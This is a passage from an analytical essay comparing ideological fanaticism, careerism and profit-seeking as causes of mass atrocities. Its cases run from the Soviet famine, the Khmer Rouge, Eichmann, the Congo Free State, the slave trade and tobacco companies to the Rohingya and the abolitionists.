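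The party dismissed Roman Terekhov, its secretary in Kharkov, who had demanded that farms hand back grain already paid out to their workers. Kopelev remembered finding the dismissal reassuring, because the party seemed to be punishing the man responsible for the hunger. But in Terekhov's account, which *Pravda* published in 1964, he had reported the famine to Stalin, who accused him of making up fairy tales. Whichever account is right, people who trusted the party could take the dismissal as proof that the system worked. Kopelev wrote, "And so we continued to believe our rulers and our newspapers."

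*Idle, Drunk and Good-for-Nothing* (Mattingly, 2018) puts the consensus among demographers and historians at about 3.9 million deaths in Ukraine. Estimates for the whole Soviet Union range from 5.7 to 8.7 million. Historians still dispute whether Stalin set out to kill Ukrainians or was willing to let them die for the sake of the plan.

Kopelev's account needs some caution, since he wrote it decades later, after changing sides. He also had a practical reason to show loyalty, because the police had arrested him in 1929, at 16, for associating with supporters of Bukharin and Trotsky. But his later conduct suggests that his convictions were real. In 1945, as a major in the Red Army's political department, he complained to his superiors about murder and rape by Soviet troops in East Prussia, when a careerist would have kept quiet, and he spent the next nine years in a camp and a prison. Yet twelve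 years before that complaint, he had been able to reconcile his conscience to taking food from starving families, when he could see them as obstacles to a better future.

### Did Stalin believe it?

We can learn little from a young activist's sincerity about the people who gave the orders. Kopelev himself came to think that Stalin was protecting his power, which would mean that believers carried out a cynic's policy. In his view, collective farms had brought millions of peasants together in organisations that might one day act independently, and Stalin feared even the devoted local Communists who ran them, because they took the party's promises literally.

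Stalin cared about power. Whoever controlled the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, controlled the country. Of the 22 people who served as full members in the period the Hoover Institution describes, only four besides Stalin died of natural causes.

After eleven years of archival research for the first part of his biography of Stalin, the historian Stephen Kotkin was convinced that Stalin believed in communism. He told Noden (2016), in *Faculty Book*, that declassified documents show Communist leaders, including Stalin, "spoke the same way behind closed doors as they did in public". This agrees with what Gould-Davies had found for the Cold War.

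But in a Politburo where a wrong phrase could get you killed, members could hardly speak freely even in private meetings. Fitzpatrick (2018), in *Just like that*, a review of Kotkin's work, adds that Stalin's public statements were often deliberately misleading, and that he left a personal archive so carefully crafted that she calls it a work of art. Diaries are a little better as evidence of what ordinary citizens believed, though they don't show what Stalin thought. Hellbeck (2009), in *The Last Soviet Dreamer*, describes collecting a large body of them from the early Stalin years, and in many the writers try hard to become the new kind of person the revolution was meant to create.

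Stalin's choices are stronger evidence of sincere belief. Forced collectivisation provoked peasant uprisings, wrecked the food supply and split the party. A leader who wanted only to stay in office could have taken the safer course proposed by the party's right wing, which was to trade manufactured goods for grain. Kotkin argues that almost no other Soviet leader would have attempted collectivisation, and that Stalin did so because he thought socialism in the countryside was necessary. But Stalin also gained from crushing the right wing, and he wanted grain to pay for factories and arms, as any ambitious ruler might.

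Stalin was probably both a believer and hungry for power. Kotkin describes him as a shrewd Machiavellian with a sincere commitment to social justice. The two motives would have been hard to separate even for Stalin, who thought the revolution depended on him. His interest in power can explain why he destroyed rivals, but it doesn't explain very well why he abolished private farming. Without that decision, the famine would not have taken the form it did.

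Belief had faded by the 1980s. At a 2015 event of the Open Society Foundations, Kotkin's interviewer recalled that most of the professed Communists he had met in Gorbachev's time were completely cynical. The party still taught the same doctrine, but it caused nothing like the deaths of 1933. This is some evidence that cynics are less dangerous, but the country had also become richer and more urban, and the party had no independent peasantry left to suppress.

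### The Khmer Rouge, 1975–79

The Communist Party of Kampuchea, which outsiders called the Khmer Rouge, captured Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975 and ordered everyone to leave. About two million people set out on foot, including hospital patients. Soldiers told them that American planes were about to bomb the city and that they could return in a few days. So on its first day, the new government broke the rules against lying and abandoning the sick. The party had already killed captured officials and suspected opponents in areas it held.

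The Khmer Rouge's leaders believed that Cambodia could move to full communism faster than any country before it, without money, markets or cities. Poor peasants were the model citizens. Townspeople became "new people", whom the authorities trusted less and often fed worse. Cadres told them that keeping them was no gain and losing them was no loss. In 1976 the party drew up a four-year plan that called for three tonnes of rice per hectare across the country, roughly three times what farmers had usually grown before the war. The party called this effort a great leap, although China's Great Leap had ended in famine.

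The land could not produce that much. Local officials who were afraid to admit it reported good harvests and sent away rice that their workers needed. In December 1976 Pol Pot, the party's leader, told colleagues that there was a sickness inside the party and compared hidden enemies to microbes. The police took suspects to prisons such as S-21, in Phnom Penh, where interrogators tortured them into confessing that they worked for the CIA, the Soviet KGB or Vietnam. More than 12,000 people, many of them party members, passed through S-21, and only a handful survived. Hou Yuon, a prominent Communist who reportedly objected to emptying the cities, had disappeared in 1975.

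Demographers for the United Nations-backed tribunal that later tried the Khmer Rouge leaders estimated 1.7 to 2.2 million excess deaths in a population of about 8 million. They attributed about 800,000 to violence and the rest to hunger, disease and overwork. The uncertainty is large because Cambodia had held no census since 1962 and the civil war had already killed and displaced many people. The killing stopped only when the Vietnamese army took Phnom Penh in January 1979.

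Nuon Chea, the party's second-in-command, defended the project for the rest of his life. He spoke for years to Thet Sambath, a Cambodian journalist whose parents and brother had died under the regime. Thet Sambath made the conversations into the film *Enemies of the People* (2009). Nuon Chea admitted on camera that the party had killed people it regarded as traitors, and said that if it had let them live they would have taken over the party line. At his trial in 2011 he said he had served the nation and blamed Vietnam for much of what had happened. He later accepted moral responsibility but denied ordering crimes. The tribunal convicted him of crimes against humanity in 2014 and of genocide in 2018. He died in 2019.

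An old man has obvious reasons to describe his life as service, so his speeches in court are weaker evidence than his admission to Thet Sambath, which could only hurt him legally. Early hardship is evidence too. Pol Pot went into the jungle in 1963, when the movement was small and hunted, twelve years before he won power. He told the journalist Nate Thayer in 1997 that his conscience was clear. C. S. Lewis had feared that kind of conscience, but a guilty man would probably say the same.

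The war is a serious alternative explanation. American aircraft dropped roughly half a million tons of bombs on Cambodia before August 1973, and the historian Ben Kiernan estimates that the bombing killed between 50,000 and 150,000 people and drove many survivors to join the Khmer Rouge. Fighting had filled Phnom Penh with refugees who depended on American rice. Some of them would have starved whoever won, so there was a practical case for moving people closer to farmland. Vietnam was also a real enemy, and by 1977 it was fighting Cambodia along the border. Some scholars attribute much of the killing to rivalry within the party.

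Laos is the most useful comparison with Cambodia. It also had a civil war, American planes dropped far more bombs on it, and Communists took power there in the same year. They sent tens of thousands of people to harsh re-education camps, but they didn't empty the capital or abolish money, as the Khmer Rouge did, and the death toll was nowhere near a fifth of the population. So bombing and civil war can't be enough to explain what happened in Cambodia. They help explain how such a small, extreme party won, and perhaps why its young soldiers were so brutal. But the decision to remake the whole country at once came from the Khmer Rouge leaders' doctrine, and they carried out their largest purges in 1977 and 1978, four years or more after the bombing stopped.

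### Where the cases agree and where they differ

In each case the authorities first made an exception to ordinary morality for people they could present as enemies, and then enlarged the category. Robespierre supported executing the king, and later his own friends. Soviet officials turned on rich peasants, then on poor ones who had missed a quota, then on the Communists who had collected the grain. The Khmer Rouge killed the old regime's officers first and later their own regional leaders. The authorities never had to declare murder or theft acceptable in general, and Robespierre could still regard himself as a defender of the innocent.

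Compassion became suspect in all three countries. Robespierre called pardon cruel, Kopelev was ashamed of his pity, and Nuon Chea thought that sparing traitors would have lost the revolution. A frightened or ambitious ruler can punish subordinates for showing mercy, but the most distinctive effect of belief was probably that people like Kopelev learned to condemn themselves for feeling pity, even when no policeman could have detected it.

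In all three movements, setbacks also led to a search for culprits. Fear explains why Cambodian cadres reported harvests that did not exist, but Stalin had a good explanation for the missing grain and still chose to blame enemies.

The argument that a vast future good justifies mass death fits some of these cases better than others. Kopelev reasoned that millions might die for the universal triumph of communism. Robespierre argued mainly from self-defence and from what traitors deserved, so a rule against trading present lives for future ones would not have stopped him. The way people were killed also differed. The French government guillotined people it wanted dead, while most deaths in the Soviet case came from the seizure of food. In Cambodia, both kinds of policy killed large numbers of people.

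The scale of the killing varied even more. Leaving out the Vendée, the Terror killed about one French person in 700 or 800. The famine killed roughly one in eight people in Ukraine, and the Khmer Rouge's rule killed more than one in five Cambodians. Differences in sincerity probably don't explain why the death rate under Pol Pot was more than a hundred times the rate under Robespierre. The Soviet and Cambodian governments controlled the food supply, which Robespierre never did to the same extent, and nobody inside either country was in a position to remove the leader.

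Self-interest helped to end the Terror. Joseph Fouché, who had overseen mass executions at Lyon, plotted with other deputies against Robespierre because he feared he would be executed next. His part in stopping a true believer fits the argument that self-interest restrains fanatics, but self-interest hadn't restrained Fouché himself at Lyon. A Soviet memoirist quoted in The New York Review of Books later excused the killing of old Communists by saying that such killings happen in every revolution, since the Jacobins had guillotined their rivals too.

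Kopelev's hero, whose example he followed as a young believer, was less devoted than he had thought. Kopelev wrote that this man, Bubyr, who headed a village council and helped collect the grain, was the embodiment of truth and justice and did not know fear. Mattingly checked the archives and survivors' testimony and found that Bubyr had used the post to make money, and that the authorities later prosecuted him for cowardice at the front.

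## The argument that careerists and profit-seekers do more harm

In the spring of 1944 the SS officer Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, arrived in Hungary with a staff of perhaps 200. Between mid-May and early July they deported about 437,000 Jews, most of them to Auschwitz. They could work so fast because some 20,000 Hungarian gendarmes rounded people up, while railwaymen and clerks arranged the trains. Some of these helpers hated Jews, but people who only wanted to keep their jobs could do the work too.

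Those who think self-interest is the greater danger can point out that committed believers are scarce, while any government or company can hire people who will do what the job requires. People can also kill on a vast scale for profit, without any ideology, whenever working others to death or selling them something deadly is more profitable than leaving them alone.

### Eichmann in Jerusalem and in Argentina

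The most famous example of a dangerous careerist is Adolf Eichmann, as Hannah Arendt described him in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) after reporting on his trial for *The New Yorker*. In her account, he was a failed student and travelling salesman who joined the Nazi Party and the SS in 1932 because an acquaintance suggested it, and he never read *Mein Kampf*. She wrote that apart from great diligence about his own promotion, "he had no motives at all". He spent months explaining to a German Jewish police officer why he had never risen above lieutenant colonel, and he said that his conscience would have troubled him only if he had failed to carry out his orders.

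Arendt called this thoughtlessness, by which she meant an inability to see anything from another person's point of view. She did not mean that Eichmann was stupid or a mere cog. She wrote that "in politics obedience and support are the same", and she thought the court was right to hang him.

The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth undermined this portrait in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), using papers and recordings from Eichmann's years in hiding. In 1957 he met regularly with other Nazis in Buenos Aires, at the home of Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. They planned a book and recorded their conversations. In passages that The American Interest (2014) quotes from Stangneth's book, Eichmann said that the "cautious bureaucrat" in him was accompanied by a fanatical warrior. He said he had no regrets and would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3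 million Jews in their statistics.

The judges in Jerusalem never heard Eichmann say this on tape. The Spokesman-Review's *Nazi tapes provide a chilling sequel to the Eichmann trial* (2022) reports that prosecutors had more than 700 pages of transcripts, but Eichmann claimed they distorted his words, and the court accepted only his handwritten notes on them. Sassen had recorded about 70 hours but then taped over most of it, and 15 hours survive.

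Eichmann tailored what he said to his audience both times. In Buenos Aires he wanted to impress Nazis, and Arendt thought bragging was one of his worst vices, while in Jerusalem he wanted to escape the gallows. His conduct during the war is better evidence. In July 1944, after Hungary's head of state had ordered the deportations to stop, Eichmann sent off another train with more than 1,000 Jews, although an official who was only doing his job could have waited for instructions.

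Hungary also provides some support for the idea that greed can restrain killing. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had sent a man to Budapest who let Jews buy their way out for enormous sums. One deal eventually brought nearly 1,700 of them to Switzerland, though the bribes saved very few people compared with the number deported. Eichmann testified that he was annoyed because an outsider had taken over emigration, on which he considered himself the expert, so even here it is hard to separate the fanatic from the careerist.

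The American Interest defends Arendt by arguing that she had read the most damning passages, which *Life* magazine published in 1960, and saw Eichmann as a joiner who needed a movement more than its ideas. But it grants that she was probably wrong to say the party never convinced him. A man who sincerely adopts a doctrine because he wants to belong is still a believer. The historian Christopher Browning concluded that "Arendt grasped an important concept but not the right example."

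Stangneth largely agrees. She told Beckerman in *Taking the Banality Out of Evil* that people who want only comfort and a career make atrocities possible, but that a murderous machine needs engineers as well as cogs. In her view, Eichmann was one of the engineers, who exploited other people's unthinking diligence and later pretended to be a cog.

That much of Arendt's general point holds, but it doesn't show that careerists are the greater danger. If every government can find people to run its trains, careerists explain how a few committed people can kill millions, but not why only some governments commit genocide. This is the reverse of Hume's account of religious parties, in which the leaders were self-interested and the followers sincere.

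### Cruel leaders and sincere followers

Hume's arrangement reappears in Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They worry about leaders with strongly "malevolent" personalities, which they describe using four traits. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own gain, narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance, psychopaths are callous and feel little guilt, and sadists enjoy other people's pain. Althaus and Baumann think Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had strong traits of this kind. Stalin, for example, gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims.

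Such people often want power badly, and during political chaos they have an advantage over rivals who are reluctant to betray and murder. Many dictators also successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries. This is easier in a movement full of people who really are selfless, because they expect a leader to resemble them. Psychologists know little about the people who hide their selfishness best, because most studies of psychopaths use prisoners, who were caught.

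Althaus and Baumann point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. Kotkin's interviewer remembered cynical Communists in Gorbachev's time, so fading belief could explain why Gorbachev did less harm than Stalin. It explains Khrushchev less well, because by most accounts he was a sincere Communist, yet his government released huge numbers of prisoners from the camps. Personality may be part of the reason, but he had also seen what terror did to the party.

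The evidence that personality causes atrocities is weak, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. Historians look harder for cruelty in leaders who did terrible things and may overlook it in those who did good. Althaus and Baumann also say fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities. They chose to study personality partly because so many people were already working against dangerous ideologies.

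A malevolent leader is also a poor example of self-interest. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, a forum post, treats malevolence and fanaticism as major dangers and plain selfishness as a lesser one. In the comments, its author argues that altruists could strike deals more easily with purely selfish people than with people who want others to suffer. Surveys also link several of the dark traits to support for political violence, so a person can be both callous and committed to a cause.

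### Rubber and hostages in the Congo Free State

The second half of the argument depends on cases in which people killed for money without wanting anyone dead. One is the Congo, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. He had persuaded other European powers that he meant to end the slave trade there. The colony was short of money when the pneumatic tyre created a rubber boom. In 1891 and 1892 Leopold declared that vacant land and everything growing on it belonged to the state. He leased large areas to private companies, including Abir and Anversoise, in which the state kept a large share.

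Roes (2010) describes in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* how the companies forced villagers to collect wild rubber. They stationed armed men in each village and set a regular quota, which they called a tax. If the village fell short, the guards beat people or took hostages. If it kept falling short, soldiers burned the crops and massacred the inhabitants. Lowes and Montero report in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* that European agents earned more when they delivered more rubber, and that the companies killed chiefs who would not cooperate and replaced them with outsiders who would.

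Nobody knows how many people died, because nobody had counted the population beforehand. Lowes and Montero repeat an estimate of 10 million deaths between 1880 and 1920, about half the population. *Atrocities in the Congo Free State* gives a range of 1.2 to 10 million for the fall in population. The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson, quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz, puts the population at between 10.5 and 15 million in 1885 and about 10 million in the 1920s, so the fall could have been as small as half a million. The fall in population also differs from the number of deaths, because a population can shrink when fewer children are born. Epidemics killed many people, though forced labour, hunger and flight made the epidemics worse.

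Olson's settled bandit argument implies that a company with a long lease will look after its workers and its rubber vines. Abir's 1892 contract ran for 30 years, yet *Blood Rubber* (Lowes and Montero 2016), an earlier version of their study, describes villagers struggling to meet their quotas as wild rubber became scarce. This is probably because the shareholders held the lease but the agents decided how to treat the villagers, including whom to flog. An agent who expected to go home with his commission in a few years had no reason to care how much rubber would be left when the lease ended in 1922.

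The self-interest of outsiders helped to end the system. Leopold's land claims shut other European merchants out of the rubber trade, and Roes writes that their protests were the nucleus of the later humanitarian campaign. Its best-known leader, E. D. Morel, was a shipping clerk who noticed that ships brought rubber from the Congo and took back mainly guns and ammunition. He gave up his job to campaign, which a cynic would not have done. Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908. Lowes and Montero found that, a century later, people living just inside the old Abir and Anversoise boundaries were still poorer, less educated and less healthy than people living just outside them.

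### The Atlantic slave trade

Slave ships carried about 12.5 million Africans towards the Americas, and around 1.8 million of them died on the crossing. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts the trade's total death toll above 15 million, which must include people who died in Africa or on the plantations. The essay finds that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, but it leaves the slave trade out of that ranking because most of the deaths came earlier. A list starting in 1500 would probably be less dominated by fanaticism.

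Merchants had a reason to keep their captives alive, because they earned nothing from a dead one, and death rates on the crossing fell from roughly one in five in the seventeenth century to about one in ten by the end of the eighteenth. But the profit motive protected captives only while they were worth more alive than dead. In 1781 the crew of the British ship *Zong* threw about 130 captives into the sea, saying that water was running out, and the owners claimed £30 each from their insurers. The policy did not cover captives who died of illness, so the owners stood to collect more for a sick person who was drowned than for one who died on board. A jury sided with the owners, though a higher court then allowed a new trial. On Caribbean sugar estates, many planters calculated that buying new captives was cheaper than letting enslaved people raise children.

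Moral conviction ended the British slave trade, which self-interest had kept going for centuries. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) showed that the trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it in 1807. That seriously weakened the historian Eric Williams's argument, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), that Britain gave up the trade once it was no longer profitable. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) later estimated that suppressing the trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. Enslaved people's revolts raised the cost of slavery, but in Britain the pressure to ban the trade came largely from religious campaigners, the sort of people opponents called fanatics.

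### What the tobacco companies knew

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the cancer research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. That December the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York to discuss new evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. The next month they placed a statement in more than 400 newspapers calling their customers' health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

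Other internal documents, which became public largely through leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s, are blunter. In 1963 the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". A 1969 memo from the same company includes the line "doubt is our product". In 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century. Many of them would have smoked even if the companies had been honest, so concealment accounts for only part of that number.

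A cigarette company can profit even when its product kills its customers, because they buy so many cigarettes before they die. The historian Robert Proctor (2012) estimated that manufacturers earned about a penny per cigarette. Someone who smokes 20 a day for 40 years buys 292,000 cigarettes, worth about $2,900 to the manufacturer. If smoking then kills that person ten years early, the company loses about $730 on another 73,000 cigarettes. The company would prefer its customers to live longer, but it would lose far more if a warning persuaded them never to start.

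Self-interest did eventually change what the companies said. Liggett, a small manufacturer that feared lawsuits would bankrupt it, admitted in 1997 that smoking causes cancer and handed over documents in return for a settlement. The next year the biggest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. This fits the idea that cynics give way when resisting becomes too expensive, but it took more than four decades and many lawsuits to reach that point.

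Tobacco deaths would not appear in the ranking of atrocities whatever its starting date, because *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts only intentional mass killing. It argues that intentions predict future harm better than accidents do. That argument is reasonable, but counting only intentional killing excludes most of the harm profit-seekers do, since they usually kill as a side effect. The question of intent also complicates the Congo case. *The Crime of the Congo* (2023) describes a continuing dispute among historians that began when Adam Hochschild wrote in 1998 that the deaths there were not, strictly speaking, genocide. A ranking of deliberate killings can show that fanatics commit most of the worst massacres, but not that they do more harm overall.

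### How much of it was greed?

The main reply is that beliefs did much to support colonial greed. Officials in Brussels justified forced labour by saying that colonised people should pay for their own administration and civilisation. Slave traders and planters said that Africans were inferior, or that slavery would make them Christians. Roes also objects to explaining the Congo through Leopold's greed. He sees the colony as mainly a political project, since Leopold spent heavily on expeditions to the Nile and grand buildings in Belgium, as ardent imperialists elsewhere might have done. Many of those who carried out the violence had their own reasons.

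Timing is a fair test of how much the beliefs mattered. Europeans had talked of civilising the Congo since before 1885, but the rubber quotas began only after the price of rubber rose. Williams similarly wrote that racism was the consequence of slavery, not its cause. Racism and the civilising mission made these crimes easier to defend, but they don't explain why the crimes happened when they did.

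Beliefs do help to explain who suffered. The historian David Eltis has argued that shipping European convicts and vagrants to the Americas as slaves would have been cheaper than buying Africans. Europeans had worked convicts to death in galleys and sold them as indentured servants, but they would not enslave them and their children for life. The planters' beliefs about which people they could own limited their greed.

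## The argument that the content of a belief matters more than its strength

The planters may have been quite casual in their belief about whom they could own, but it still determined whom they enslaved. On the view that content matters more, we should look first at what people believe about others, and above all about whom they may hurt. Most accounts of fanaticism concentrate instead on how people believe. Law and Religion Forum's *The Constituents of Fanaticism* (2022) summarises a history by the political theorist Zachary Goldsmith, who finds ten recurring marks of fanaticism, among them certainty, passion, messianism and a lack of limits in politics. A believer in almost any doctrine could show most of them.

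### Mass killing as security policy

In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) develops this view by rejecting two common accounts of why governments kill civilians. One, held by many scholars following Popper, Berlin and Arendt, is that extraordinary aims drive the killing. On this account, leaders want to remake society, or hate some group so much that they abandon ordinary morality. Daniel Goldhagen went furthest, arguing that "eliminationist anti-Semitism" among ordinary Germans was enough to motivate the Holocaust.

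Sceptics reply that they find few devoted ideologues among the killers. Some explain mass killing as a brutal but rational way to win a war or keep power, while others point to orders, routine and peer pressure. Both groups tend to see ideology as a pretext.

Leader Maynard argues that the killers mostly rely on ideas every state uses to run an army and a police force, for example that enemies are dangerous, that criminals deserve punishment and that soldiers must do hard things. Hardliners push these ideas until unarmed civilians look like proper targets. He thinks both camps are wrong to assume that ideology matters only if the killers fervently believe in a perfect society.

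In 1915, for example, Ottoman leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia in the First World War. Very few Armenians did, and the government had milder ways to protect itself. Other empires had similar fears about their minorities but did not try to annihilate them, although Russia deported Jews and Germans in huge numbers. The comparison is fairly good evidence that war alone did not make genocide inevitable. Mass killing can also be bad strategy. Guatemala's army massacred Maya villagers while fighting left-wing guerrillas, and the massacres led many Maya to join the guerrillas.

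### Six hardline ideas in Myanmar

Leader Maynard identifies six clusters of ideas that make such killing seem justified. He uses the case of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, to show how people come to accept these ideas. In August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked about 30 police posts. The army burned villages, killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. The table matches each cluster to something people in Myanmar said or did.

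| Hardline idea | Example from Myanmar |
|---|---|
| The civilians are a threat | A village administrator said of Muslims that "they are violent and they multiply like crazy" |
| They are guilty of serious crimes | A Buddhist abbot said they "stole our land, our food and our water" |
| They are not part of our community | Officials called them "Bengalis", and most had no citizenship |
| Violence against them is dutiful and soldierly | A prominent monk told soldiers about an ancient king whose advisers said that killing unbelievers hardly counted |
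| Violence will bring great benefits | The army's commander called the "Bengali problem" an "unfinished job" |
| There is no real alternative | The army presented its "clearance operations" as a necessary answer to terrorism |

The commander's remark fits its cluster only loosely, because he did not say what finishing the job would achieve. The administrator admitted he had never met a Muslim and thanked Facebook for telling him the truth. He and the abbot spoke after the worst of the killing, so they may have been making excuses for it. But in interviews published in 2015, a woman who worked for a Buddhist nationalist organisation had already said that Muslims learned from childhood that killing would bring them blessings. Few of these people had anything to gain in the region where the Rohingya lived, so greed is a poor explanation for their support. However, none of them did the killing,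 and the soldiers who did may have had other reasons.

### How a doctrine moves people who barely believe it

Leader Maynard thinks that most perpetrators are half-believers, and that a doctrine can make even doubters comply, as it did in the late Soviet Union.

Suppose that 10 of 100 officials think a minority is plotting treason. The other 90 doubt it, but each thinks that nearly everyone else is convinced and that objecting would end his career. All 100 will sign the deportation orders. If the accepted doctrine had been that the minority were loyal citizens, the same fear of standing out would have led those 90 to leave the minority alone. The officials comply because of social pressure, but what they do depends on the doctrine.

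Something like this may have happened in Serbia in the early 1990s. Leader Maynard notes rather little evidence of mass nationalist extremism there, although Slobodan Milošević's nationalist appeals worked. Some Serbs were sincere nationalists, but many others may have gone along with what looked like the dominant mood. The careerists who ran the trains for Eichmann fit this account too.

If believers, half-believers and cynics all count as evidence for the power of ideology, it is hard to see what would count against it. Leader Maynard tries to answer this by showing that the justifications existed before the violence and match its pattern. But all four of his main cases, Stalin's repression, Allied bombing in the Second World War, Guatemala and Rwanda, ended in mass killing. He says this doesn't undermine his method, because he is reconstructing how each killing came about, as a detective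 would. That method can show how hardline ideas contributed to the killings, but not how often people hold such ideas without killing anyone.

### Zeal in a good cause

If content matters most, strong belief in the right doctrine should sometimes make people less dangerous. There is some evidence of this even among armed groups. Frelimo in Mozambique and the MPLA in Angola, both Marxist movements, were at first averse to attacking civilians. After independence, their leaders' commitment faded and they recruited more opportunists to put down insurgencies. Leader Maynard reports that their restraint then eroded. The insurgencies may also have made them more brutal, but weaker belief did not make the movements gentler.

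*The Freshness of Fanaticism* (2007), by the political scientist Joel Olson, makes a bolder case for zeal, drawing on the speeches of the American abolitionist Wendell Phillips. Olson treated zealotry as a political strategy rather than a defect of temperament. Zealots divide people into friends and enemies so that those in between have to choose. He thought this could serve democracy when moderates were prolonging an injustice.

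Moderation did have victims. In December 1862 Abraham Lincoln proposed a constitutional amendment that would have paid states to abolish slavery at any time before 1900, so a child born into slavery that year might have waited until the age of 37 to be freed. Cassam agrees with Joel Olson about the limits of moderation, and asks why anyone should have balanced the interests of slaves against those of their owners. But he thinks what Olson admired was radicalism, meaning the pursuit of rapid and sweeping change by unconventional methods. A radical can doubt himself and make some compromises. The historian Aileen Kraditor, on whom Cassam relies, saw even William Lloyd Garrison's demand for immediate emancipation as partly tactical, because the more he demanded, the more anyone meeting him halfway would have to concede.

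In 1854 Garrison publicly burned a copy of the United States Constitution because it protected slavery. But he rejected all government based on force and believed that persuasion could reach the conscience of even the worst slaveholder.

Like Garrison, John Brown wanted to end slavery, but he killed for it. On the night of 24 May 1856, a few days after pro-slavery men had sacked Lawrence, Kansas, Brown led a small party, including four of his sons, to cabins near Pottawatomie Creek. They took five pro-slavery settlers outside and hacked them to death with broadswords. None of the five owned slaves. Mahala Doyle, whose husband and two older sons were among the dead, begged Brown's men to spare her 16-year-old son, and they did.

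There is no reason to think Brown opposed slavery more strongly than Garrison, whom a Boston mob had dragged through the streets with a rope in 1835. Their beliefs differed over which means the cause permitted. Hare had said something similar about liberals, who may spread their ideals but only by certain means. In a constitution he drafted in 1858, Brown described slavery as a "barbarous, unprovoked, and unjustifiable war" by some citizens on others. On that view, slavery's supporters were enemy combatants, and killing them could seem like defence.

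The contrast became less sharp later. After Brown's failed raid on the arsenal at Harpers Ferry, Virginia hanged him on 2 December 1859. Garrison still called himself a man of peace and refused on principle to use violence himself, but that evening he wished success to every slave insurrection in the South. Phillips spoke at Brown's funeral.

Some scholars would not treat Brown as evidence against zeal. The historian John Stauffer, quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *The Abolitionist Imagination*, argues that people facing an evil like slavery often need absolute principles as the basis of "a more humane fanaticism". That is a good defence of refusing to compromise with slaveholders, but a much weaker one of killing five men who owned no slaves and whose deaths freed nobody. It is also hard to say how much zeal did to end slavery. Abolitionists helped to make slavery the central issue in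 American politics, but it took an army under Lincoln, a moderate for most of his career, and the flight of huge numbers of enslaved people to end it.

### What moved the people who rescued Jews

Rescuers in Nazi-occupied Europe risked their lives to protect people, but few seem to have acted mainly on abstract principles. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), the sociologists Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 rescuers and 126 comparable people who had not been rescuers. They concluded that 11 per cent of the rescuers had acted mainly on principles such as justice, 37 per cent in response to the suffering of particular people, and 52 per cent in response to the expectations of a group they respected, such as a church or a resistance network. About two-thirds of the rescuers had begun after somebody asked them for help.

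Rescuers and non-rescuers did not differ much in how religious they were, but rescuers were considerably more likely to recall parents who taught them that moral duties apply to everyone. This supports the idea that a belief's content matters more than its strength. A large share of rescuers followed a group's expectations, which suggests that norms can lead people without strong convictions into rescue as well as murder. The evidence has limits, because the Oliners asked people to explain decisions they had made four decades earlier. Most of the rescuers had also received official honours on the testimony of Jews who survived, so the sample largely leaves out those whose efforts failed.

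People could be hostile to Jews and still believe they had a duty to save them. In August 1942 the Catholic novelist Zofia Kossak-Szczucka circulated a leaflet in Warsaw protesting against the murder of the Jews. She wrote that Polish Catholics still considered Jews the political, economic and ideological enemies of Poland, but that God required Catholics to protest. She then helped found an underground council that hid Jews and gave them money and forged papers. In 1943 the Germans sent her to Auschwitz, which she survived. She held one of the six hardline ideas, that Jews were a threat, but she also believed that nobody may murder an enemy, and she acted on that belief.

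The political scientist Robert Braun found that Jews in mostly Protestant areas of the Netherlands were more likely to escape deportation if they lived near a Catholic church, and that in mostly Catholic areas the same was true of Jews who lived near a Protestant one. He argued that religious minorities felt more sympathy for another threatened minority, and that their close, separate networks made it easier to hide people. Doctrine alone can't explain this pattern, since Catholics in both areas had the same catechism, but belonging to a minority apparently made them more likely to help.

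### Why humane aims did not protect the Bolsheviks' victims

The Bolsheviks wanted to end poverty and exploitation everywhere, yet Kopelev still took food from starving families. Leader Maynard would look less at those aims than at the threats the Bolsheviks saw. He treats Stalin's terror as an effort to secure the Soviet state rather than part of a long-standing plan to transform society. In July 1937 the secret police gave its regional offices quotas for shooting nearly 76,000 "anti-Soviet elements" and sending 193,000 to camps. Stalin's colleague Vyacheslav Molotov still maintained in old age that the terror had removed a fifth column before the war.

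Concern for security explains the terror of 1937 better than it explains the famine. A peasant who wanted to keep his own land and cow threatened only a government that meant to abolish private farming, so the government's utopian aim helped to make him an enemy. Leader Maynard partly allows for this, since he accepts that what people try to secure depends on their wider goals, but the famine suggests that he gives those goals too little weight.

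The Volokh Conspiracy's *Did Joseph Stalin Commit Genocide?* (2010) goes further and blames the doctrine as a whole, arguing that Stalin's personality was secondary because almost every communist regime committed very similar mass murders. But the regimes' death tolls differed greatly. Fidel Castro's government executed thousands of people, whereas Mao's policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions. The label "communism" covers too many different outlooks to predict much.

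The Bolsheviks' beliefs about means are more informative. In 1920 Lenin told a congress of young Communists that their morality was "entirely subordinated to the interests of the proletariat's class struggle". The doctrine had a humane goal but no rule to protect a peasant who got in the way. Anyone could have learned this from the speech more than a decade before the famine.

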